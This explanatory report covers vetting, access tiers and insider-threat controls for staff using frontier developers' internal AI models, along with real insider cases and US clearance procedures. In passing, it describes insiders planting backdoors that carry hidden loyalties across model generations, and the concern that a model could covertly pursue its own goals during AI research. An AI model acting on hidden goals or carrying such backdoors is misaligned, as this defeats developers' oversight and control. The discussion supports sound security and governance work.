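# Personnel Vetting and Access Tiers for Staff Using Frontier AI Research Models

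## Why staff access to internal research models is a security question

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, use their newest models internally before selling them, and some models are never sold. Engineers write code with these models, researchers design and run experiments with them, and safety teams test them for dangerous abilities. A research model is one that staff use for AI research or other sensitive science, often before public release or instead of it. Internal deployment means making a model available to the developer's own staff and systems rather than to customers.

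Governments protect classified programs by investigating the people who work on them and limiting what each person can access. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have AI companies do something similar to guard against insiders, meaning employees, contractors, executives or anyone else with authorized access who could misuse it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the term to AI models that act against their developer's intentions, but background checks and clearances work only on people.

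### What staff can reach that the public cannot

The head start staff get over customers varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Even then, Anthropic gave the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

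Developers sometimes keep a model internal with no planned release date. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed no internal-only model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best commercial model at the time. By August, Anthropic had disclosed "Model 2", which it did not plan to release and which staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depended on the measure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, roughly a month of progress, but scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. The second gap matters more here because AI research is the work for which a developer would want to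 keep a model to itself. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because competitors would use them too.

Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions, often for good reasons. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and usually add filters. But refusals would hide what a model can do from an evaluator testing how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, so evaluators use "helpful-only" models, which comply with whatever the user asks. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial, comparing people who had its help with people who had Opus 4.6 or no AI. It has also run models without cyber safeguards for evaluation, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on company security, adds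 another type, "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

Developers also have less defensible reasons to keep looser controls on internal models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, points out that safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, and that a developer's reputation suffers less when an internal tool misbehaves than when a product does. The report says this is partly inference, because companies had published so little about their internal practice.

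Stix and colleagues outline three arrangements for access to these models, which could be open to the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of leaders. Contractors can also have access, in large numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where workers converse with models and rate their answers, used models with the bioweapon filters off. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about these workers, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was safe.

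### How withholding a model moves the risk

If a developer decides not to sell a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, staff can still misuse it even though the public has no access. The defenses that the developer built against customers (refusals, filters, account bans) may not apply to employees. Outside testers, who would normally probe a product at launch, may never see the model.

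Delaney and colleagues argue that this risk should be judged by how much more an insider could do with the internal model than with AI that anyone can buy. By that measure, an employee who can chat with an internal model adds almost no risk if the model is no more capable and no less restricted than the public one. The risk from the same employee grows whenever the internal model becomes more capable relative to the public one or loses a safeguard.

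None of this makes withholding a model from public release a mistake. Withholding greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, and those who remain are employees whom the developer knows and whose activity it can log. It also doesn't obviously help outside thieves, since Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But the remaining risk of misuse comes from staff, and customer-facing safeguards do little to reduce it.

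California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, though neither law sets a minimum standard. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires protection against insider threats, but it binds only its signatories.

### Five things an insider could do

The most discussed harm is copying the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Whoever holds a copy can therefore use it at will and strip out the safeguards, without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a developer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)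 notes. This harm requires access to the weights or to the systems that store them. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal, and most staff can do their jobs through an interface that never lets them read the file. Someone with only chat access can still attempt a weaker version by training an imitation on the model's answers, though the experts RAND consulted were very unsure how well that works.

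Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, are held in code, documents and people's heads. RAND observes that a model's architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. Stealing it does not require access to the model.

An employee needs only a chat window, or an API key for access through code, to get dangerous outputs from a model, such as help with a pathogen or an intrusion. A helpful-only model gives this help when asked, while a safeguarded model requires a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its refusals. Securing the weights doesn't prevent either kind of misuse. In an incident that came to light in April 2026, a few contractors obtained a key that gave access to Mythos Preview without anyone taking the weights.

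An insider could also secretly alter a model, but would need permission to fine-tune it (train it further) or influence over the data, code or tests used to develop the next one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders can plant triggers or poison training data without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. Stix and colleagues describe the worst variant, in which an employee tampers with training data so that a backdoor survives from one generation of models to the next and each new model keeps a hidden loyalty to that employee. Ordinary chat access isn't enough for this, though control of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, allows a crude and more visible version.

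Last, an insider could divert computing power. Employees use large clusters to train and run models, so the relevant access is permission to start jobs. On its own, this looks like the mildest of the five risks, closer to embezzlement than catastrophe. It becomes serious in combination with the others, because one person with enough unmonitored computing power could fine-tune the safeguards out of a model or run many copies of it at once.

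A single count of "people with access" hides important differences in what those people can do. Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators separate counts of people who can query a model, those who can fine-tune it, those who can access its weights, and those who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

### The measures, applied to one request

When an employee asks to run a biology evaluation on an unreleased model with its refusals removed, several kinds of control might apply, and people discussing the subject often don't distinguish between them.

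Vetting is how the company judges whether it can trust an employee with access, both before granting it and for as long as the employee has it. Continuous vetting handles the ongoing part by automatically checking records throughout employment instead of reinvestigating occasionally. Neither initial nor continuous vetting addresses biology or this model.

An access tier is a level of permission that comes with set vetting, monitoring and obligations. For example, an employee's tier might let them chat with unreleased models but not with helpful-only ones. However trustworthy they are, they can't use a helpful-only model until the company moves them to a higher tier, with its heavier vetting and logging.

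Need-to-know limits access by task, so even a trusted person sees only what the job requires. An employee working on the biology evaluations may therefore be given access that a colleague in the same tier working on chip design is refused. Compartmentalization applies the same idea across the organization by dividing information, systems and people so that few staff have access to everything. The biology evaluator, for example, might see the model's answers but never its weights or training method.

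Under a two-person rule, also called dual authorization, a second authorized person must take part in a sensitive act. Here, that person would approve the run or jointly start it. Anthropic already applies such a rule to model weights, where a second employee must approve each access request.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. A company cannot issue one, and holding one does not entitle an employee to access any AI model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient and suggests expanding clearances or "clearance-like" mechanisms, a term that could cover very different arrangements.

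Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity, categories that fit these measures well. Vetting addresses motive, while tiers, need-to-know and the two-person rule restrict opportunity. Means depend mostly on what the model can do and what it will refuse. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the danger and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch, which is a reason not to rely on vetting alone.

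### RAND's Security Levels

Most later proposals use the scale from RAND's report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and defines five Security Levels according to which attackers a system at each level could likely stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of personnel and access measures |
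|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Regular mandatory training; drills that identify careless employees |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat program; approval by several people for sensitive actions |
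| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Advanced insider threat program; occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The insider considered at SL3 is a disgruntled employee or someone with similar means. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed, blackmailed or planted presumably belongs at a higher level. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

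The experts disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure them without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested easing the trade-off between security and access with interfaces that let people work with a model but not copy it.

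*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies at roughly SL3. That looks generous for protection against insiders, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 report said its protections were not built to withstand "sophisticated insiders", which it defined by access rather than skill. The term covers any insider who has standing access to the systems that handle the weights or who can request temporary access. That includes more or less everyone who could steal the weights directly.

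The scale also measures only protection against the theft of weights. RAND excluded the misuse of legitimate interfaces, tampering with models, and the protection of source code and architecture. A developer could reach SL5 and still not stop an employee from asking a helpful-only model for a pathogen protocol.

### What *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues addressed internal use more directly. They were mainly concerned that an AI system could covertly pursue its own goals while doing AI research, and that a company could gather enormous power unobserved. They excluded rogue employees from their scope but noted that the same controls could help against human misuse.

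Under the scheme, a developer would test a model before staff could use it, as many developers already do before public release, and would tighten controls only if the results crossed thresholds set in advance. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would run the tests, apply the technical restrictions and report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board would decide whether to deploy the model internally and, if so, write an internal usage policy saying who may use it, for what, and on what conditions.

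Under the report's proposed policies, staff would get access on a need-to-know basis, and access would narrow as models grew more capable. There would be at least two tiers: full access for selected, security-cleared staff, such as security researchers, and limited or no access for others, such as product and sales teams. Staff would accept terms of use much as customers do and might have to complete training first. The proposed technical controls draw on dual-control systems for nuclear weapons and multi-party authorization in computing, and also include usage limits, logs and automatic lockouts. No employee should be able to start a large, unmonitored fine-tuning run. The report recommends securing model weights at SL4 or higher by the time internal systems can replace a top AI researcher.

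Much of the case for controlling staff access to internal research models comes by analogy from the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where US agencies regulate work long before anything reaches the market. The analogy supports having controls but is less useful for designing them. Unlike a vial of pathogen, a model responds to questions, and thousands of staff need to use it all day to do their jobs.

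Stix and colleagues also warn that limiting a model to the chief executive and a few others leaves little or no meaningful oversight, so having fewer users does not always make it safer. They would prefer a board of outside experts, or eventually of government officials who could demand clearances and background checks of the company's staff. They concede that an outside board is only as strong as its protection against being overruled or disbanded, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

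## Insider cases at AI companies and how the companies have responded

The argument for controlling staff access has so far rested on analogy and on estimates of what an insider could do. A few people have stolen from AI companies or are accused of it, and their cases give some idea of which controls would have mattered. Courts have decided only some of these cases.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centers. In March 2024 a federal grand jury charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that he had taken confidential files from Google's network while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, meaning theft for the benefit of a foreign government. In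 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

Ding's job gave him legitimate access to much of what he took, including documents on Google's AI chips and on the software that joins thousands of them into one machine. He uploaded files to a personal account for about a year from May 2022. According to the indictment, he got them past Google's monitoring by pasting their contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Google noticed another upload in December 2023, but Ding told the company's investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his older activity and found the rest only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.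 A colleague had also been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work in California.

Ding's lawyer argued at trial that the documents could hardly be trade secrets when thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury wasn't persuaded, but the argument is still useful as a description of how widely Google shared the material.

### Remote workers under stolen identities

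North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under the names of real Americans, mostly to collect their wages. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running at home, so the workers appear to log in from inside the country. In July 2025, a court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for running one of these "laptop farms", which had helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. Some of the workers also steal from their employers. In a case prosecutors announced in June 2025, an overseas worker allegedly opened files on export-controlled military technology at a California defense contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

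In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the applicant had used the name of a real person with a clean record. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and the company cut off the laptop's access that evening, before the worker had reached any company data.

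Frontier developers also attract the kind of applicant that KnowBe4 did. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. Anthropic did not say in that statement whether any of the attempts had succeeded.

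### The xAI lawsuits

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had worked on its chatbot Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage three days before resigning, and deleted logs to hide it. The company said it discovered the copying in a routine review of security logs two weeks after he left, and that he admitted it in writing when confronted. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but did not decide whether xAI's allegations were true.

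xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to hire its employees for their secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had described misconduct by departing employees and none by OpenAI. This is a much more ordinary kind of case than Ding's. The alleged beneficiary was a competitor a few miles away, and similar disputes were common in Silicon Valley long before frontier AI.

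### The recording device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI personnel found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Camera footage showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October on a charge of intercepting conversations, but no court has tested the prosecutors' account. By late November he was free on bond, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

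In that account, Alfozan relied on ordinary staff access for much of his preparation. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he asked a productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and executive areas. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI's claim that he went outside the company for technical help, using his wife's chatbot account to plan the device; the prompts covered continuous recording and how to encrypt a memory card. On 5 October a hidden camera filmed him apparently checking behind the television. The same day, OpenAI security found his unattended bag, which held a second, similar recorder.

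When prosecutors asked the court to keep him in custody, they also alleged that he was in frequent contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He answered that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) adds that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for parental leave starting on 12 October. The messages ABC quotes are about recruiting him and don't mention a recorder, and he is charged with interception, not espionage.

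It also isn't clear how much he took, if he took anything. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A month later, prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI's three categories don't include research plans and strategy papers, which are the sort of thing executives discuss in conference rooms.

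### Earlier warnings from OpenAI's staff

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people told Reuters that staff had complained internally about security for years, beginning before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

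Their main complaint was that OpenAI did not limit access on a need-to-know basis. It kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder gave some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. In another filing, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who would probably meet Saudi ministers there.

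OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository contains no model weights, and that its recent actions show its security program is working. The complaints come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom have left, and they might make much the same complaints even if the company had quietly fixed the problem. But OpenAI was evidently dissatisfied with its security too. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, a month before anyone found the recorder.

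### Which controls would have helped

The verdicts below are guesses about what would have happened, made on incomplete facts.

| Case | Legal standing | Vetting | Need-to-know | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted | Unlikely at hiring; later checks might have found his Chinese companies | Would have reduced what he could take | Only if it covered routine documents |
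| North Korean remote workers | Courts have convicted several US helpers | Yes, if someone checks identity in person | Would limit the damage | Would protect only the most sensitive systems |
| Li, xAI | Civil allegations | No | Little, as he worked on the core product | Perhaps, if large transfers needed approval |
| Recorder, OpenAI | Criminal charge, no verdict | Doubtful | Partly | No |

Checks at hiring work poorly in these cases, largely because of timing. Ding began stealing three years after he joined Google. Li, if xAI is right, took the files because he was leaving. Alfozan's case is less clear. He had come from Meta, which would have reassured most employers, but he was allegedly in touch with the Saudi royal during the year OpenAI hired him. A government investigator would have asked about foreign contacts, which a commercial check of criminal records and past employment generally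 doesn't cover. The usefulness of that question would still have depended on an honest answer, and governments have also cleared people who turned out to be spies.

A need-to-know rule works better, but it needs physical or technical enforcement. Alfozan was not permitted in the conference room but allegedly entered anyway. A lock, or an internal search tool that withheld information about executives' travel from engineers, would have been more useful than another rule. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) similarly called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

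None of the measures in the table caught anyone. Security software stopped KnowBe4's hire, logs exposed the copying at xAI, and a camera linked Alfozan to the television. Google needed both its logs and news from Beijing. These cases partly support prioritizing spending on monitoring over vetting, but the public record contains vetting's failures and almost none of its successes, because an applicant whom a company turns away never becomes a case.

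### What the known cases leave out

The known cases also leave out insiders who were never detected, and nobody knows how many there are. If Ding had stayed away from the investor conference, Google might never have looked at his uploads from 2022. People who work for an intelligence service would probably be more careful than someone who pitches a stolen idea in public, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless insiders.

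Companies also have reasons to settle incidents quietly, and the law seldom requires them to disclose one. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of model weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. A hidden listening device in a conference room wouldn't qualify. The public learned of the OpenAI case because the company called the FBI and prosecutors filed charges.

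A bigger gap for the purposes of controlling research models is that nearly all these cases are thefts of documents, code or conversations. None involves an employee who got help with a weapon from a helpful-only model, fine-tuned the safeguards out of a model, or planted a backdoor in a model's successor. The case of the contractors who got into Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 comes closer, since they got to use a restricted model. Alfozan's alleged searches also count as mild misuse of an internal AI tool. A commercial chatbot was allegedly enough when he needed technical advice that he wouldn't have wanted his employer to see.

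Misuse of outputs may happen without appearing in the public record. Theft tends to leave evidence outside the company, such as a rival's product, a start-up or a buyer. Asking a model a dangerous question leaves evidence only in the company's logs, if it keeps them, and someone has to read them to notice. Staff have also had models capable enough to misuse in this way for only a fairly short time. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to how people steal trade secrets, but not to the newer risks. Rates can't be calculated for either because no one has published how many people had access at each company.

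### Hiring people to look for insiders

AI companies have responded partly by recruiting from counterintelligence agencies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring rose from nine in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, and OpenAI's rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most salaries run from $200,000 to $500,000. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. Ma treats the figures as people hired, while the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), seems to treat them as openings. Either way, the totals are small, and both companies were growing fast in every department.

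OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and an existing US security clearance, according to Huxiu. Applicants must be fluent with tools that gather security logs, detect sensitive data leaving the network and flag unusual behavior by staff. The base salary goes up to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI sought a less senior insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, for at most $275,000. Anthropic has one post for tracking groups that attack AI laboratories from outside and another for internal risk, which includes sensitive interviews with staff. Such investigators may also pursue leaks. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, an accusation they dispute.

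The Financial Times described the wider changes in late November. According to Constantin's summary of the report, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and enclosed "tented spaces" in its offices, and in August 2025 made a former FBI agent with nearly 24 years of service its head of corporate security. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. These details are more useful than the famous names usually listed with them, because directors and advisers don't read access logs. Those names include Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, who sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, the former CIA deputy director, who advises Anthropic.

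Some of this recruitment may be aimed more at sales than at insider threats, since former intelligence officers can help companies sell to their old agencies as well as guard against those agencies' adversaries. *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026), published in the French newsletter Intelligence Online, links the hiring rush to the contracts that AI companies hope to win from the Pentagon and the spy agencies while their share prices are unsteady.

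Nvidia's experience is a reason not to expect too much from hiring counterintelligence staff. The chipmaker had hired 16 in 2026, according to Ma. In November its chief executive lost his job over an affair with a woman who US officials believe had been recruited by China's security ministry. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think the company lost any secrets.

The AI security experts who took part in the interviews and workshop behind *AI Security Priorities* also did not rank vetting among their ten most important priorities, although the full list includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities. The top ten began with a national strategy to deter theft by foreign states and better sharing of information about threats and incidents.

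### What the developers concede

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. But it conceded in its February 2026 risk report that stopping "sophisticated insiders" would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues take the term to mean people such as those working with a foreign intelligence service, but Anthropic's own definition is broader. Anthropic also warned investors that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, a risk that checks at hiring cannot remove.

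OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious actors both inside and outside the company. This is a goal, and outsiders can't tell from the framework how close the company is to meeting it.

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators an account of their insider defenses, separate from the public report on whether their models misbehave. The account would be confidential because a published list of defenses would help a malicious employee get around them. It would summarize the background checks for high-risk jobs and how the company identifies and handles worrying behavior. It would also include every breach of security rules by staff, whether or not anyone meant harm, and the number of people flagged in the period, as far as employment and privacy law allows. Developers would report whether they log all use of internal models, whether anyone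 searches those logs for odd patterns, and the results of tests that pair a mock insider with a powerful outside ally. The account would also cover a private channel for employees who think someone is trying to recruit or coerce them, which might help a person being courted by a foreign government more than any form of surveillance would.

Such reports would begin to fill the gaps in the public record, because they would cover misuse of models as well as theft, and rule-breaking that never reaches a court. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires this much detail, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond what companies now do. The reports' usefulness would also depend on how well the regulator could assess them. A company might flag few employees because its staff are trustworthy or because it isn't looking. To tell which, the regulator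 would need people with the same experience that OpenAI and Anthropic are paying up to half a million dollars a year to hire.

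## How background investigations work and how well they predict harm

Governments have vetted people for access to secrets for decades, and some of the people they approved later became spies. Most of the evidence on how well vetting works comes from national security agencies, especially American ones, because AI companies have published almost nothing comparable about their own vetting.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) sort protective measures by when they apply. Pre-trust measures, such as screening job applicants, apply before an organization gives someone access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring and confidential reporting channels, continue for as long as the person has access. Both depend on what they call foundations, including governance and workplace culture. The timing matters because most known insiders turned against their organizations after they joined.

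### From the job to the investigation

US agencies assess the job before they investigate a candidate. *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the head of a federal agency to judge how much damage someone in the job could do to national security. A job is "noncritical-sensitive" if the damage could be significant or serious, "critical-sensitive" if it could be exceptionally grave, and "special-sensitive" if it could be inestimable. Jobs that need a Secret clearance are noncritical-sensitive, and jobs that need Top Secret are critical-sensitive. Special-sensitive jobs include those with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which is intelligence that agencies keep in separate control systems.

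A job can be sensitive even if it involves no classified information. The critical-sensitive list includes jobs in which someone could independently misuse dangerous pathogens, devastate public health, or compromise critical infrastructure without detection. Running a helpful-only model with strong virology or hacking skills is close to these descriptions, although the rule covers only work for the government. The list repeatedly uses the word "independently", so sensitivity depends partly on what one person could do alone. A developer that copied the rule could therefore make a job less sensitive by requiring a colleague's approval, instead of investigating the jobholder more deeply.

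The designation determines how thorough the investigation is. The government is cutting its investigative tiers from five to three (low, moderate and high), partly so that vetted people can move between agencies more easily, according to the official fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*. Secret clearances require the moderate tier, and Top Secret clearances and SCI access require the high tier. These tiers govern how closely the government examines someone and are separate from access tiers, which govern what that person may then use.

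*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that a government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor anyone seeking a clearance, usually after making a conditional job offer. The candidate then gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire. For national security posts this has traditionally been Standard Form 86, or SF-86, which runs to more than 100 pages. It covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests and drug use, in many cases over the past seven to ten years. Investigators use the answers as leads, and a false answer can itself be grounds for denying the clearance. A proposal for AI developers adapts the idea as a "Private SF-86".

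The agency first runs quick checks of identity, citizenship, credit and law enforcement records. Because the full investigation can take months, some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point, so a candidate may see classified information before the investigation is finished. An investigator then checks the candidate's questionnaire against official records and may interview the candidate and people who know them well. Some intelligence and law enforcement jobs also require a polygraph test or a medical or psychological exam.

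### How an adjudicator decides

The investigator doesn't make the decision. A separate official, the adjudicator, reviews the file against the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as head of clearance policy.) There are thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
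- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Under the "whole-person concept", the adjudicator weighs all reliable information about the candidate, favorable and unfavorable, instead of adding up points. Nine factors determine how much a piece of bad conduct counts: how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether it was voluntary, whether they have since changed, why they did it, whether someone could use it to pressure them, and how likely they are to do it again. Adjudicators can therefore excuse past misconduct, but SEAD-4 also says that "any doubt shall be resolved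 in favor of the national security", so the government doesn't have to show that a candidate would probably do harm.

Suppose an engineer has a sister in a country known for stealing American technology. Under the foreign influence guideline, contact with her may be disqualifying if it creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure or manipulate the engineer through her. The adjudicator would consider the country, the sister's position there and how close the two are. The concern is smaller if the engineer is unlikely to have to choose between the sister's interests and those of the United States, or has deep and longstanding loyalties in America. Hiding the sister would be a separate and possibly more serious problem.

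Besides plain approval or denial, an adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning about future incidents, or approval with an exception where the agency can manage a specific risk. SEAD-4 forbids drawing a negative conclusion from mental health counseling alone, or acting against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of polygraph charts. On loyalty, the guidelines state that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only signs of its absence.

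Even then, the person is only eligible for access. According to Walsh and colleagues, the agency must also grant the clearance, and the person must need to know the particular information.

### Continuous vetting

Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared staff every five to ten years. It now enrolls all federal employees, contractors and members of the armed forces in continuous vetting. According to Walsh and colleagues, the automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records, and anything specific to the agency. People in riskier jobs get more checks. Everyone must also complete an updated questionnaire every five years and report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behavior by colleagues.

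Databases are good at catching arrests and unpaid debts, but the government still depends heavily on people to disclose their private relationships. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) describes Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old contractor at the US Pacific Command who had to report his foreign contacts as a condition of his clearance. He was having an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and passed her classified information. On his disclosure forms, he changed her name to a masculine version of it. Probably none of the seven categories would have exposed the relationship.

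### What an ordinary employer checks

A normal pre-employment check is much narrower. According to Martin and Mercer, it confirms identity from documents, searches official records for crimes, and compares the candidate's education and work history with the application. It may also screen for major financial or psychological problems, or known links to hostile groups.

| | Ordinary pre-employment check | Top Secret clearance |
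|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents | Documents, fingerprints, citizenship records |
| Crime | Official records | Official records and law enforcement databases |
| Work and education | Compared with the application | Compared with the questionnaire; interviews with people who know the candidate |
| Money | Sometimes, for major problems | Credit and federal financial databases |
| Foreign ties | Seldom | Relatives, contacts, travel and property |
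| After hiring | Varies; often nothing | Continuous vetting and duties to report |

The ordinary check mainly establishes whether applicants have lied about their identity or history. A clearance investigation also covers what might make an honest applicant vulnerable later. Much of the difference comes from data that only a government holds, so a company can't match a clearance investigation just by paying for a more expensive check.

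### When Americans turned to spying

In 1985 a commission under General Richard Stilwell complained that the Pentagon had no good evidence linking its reasons for refusing clearances to the likelihood of a leak. The Pentagon responded by founding a research center, PERSEREC, which built a database of known spies from press reports, court records and other public sources. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analyzed 150 people, and Herbig's later study extended the list to 209.

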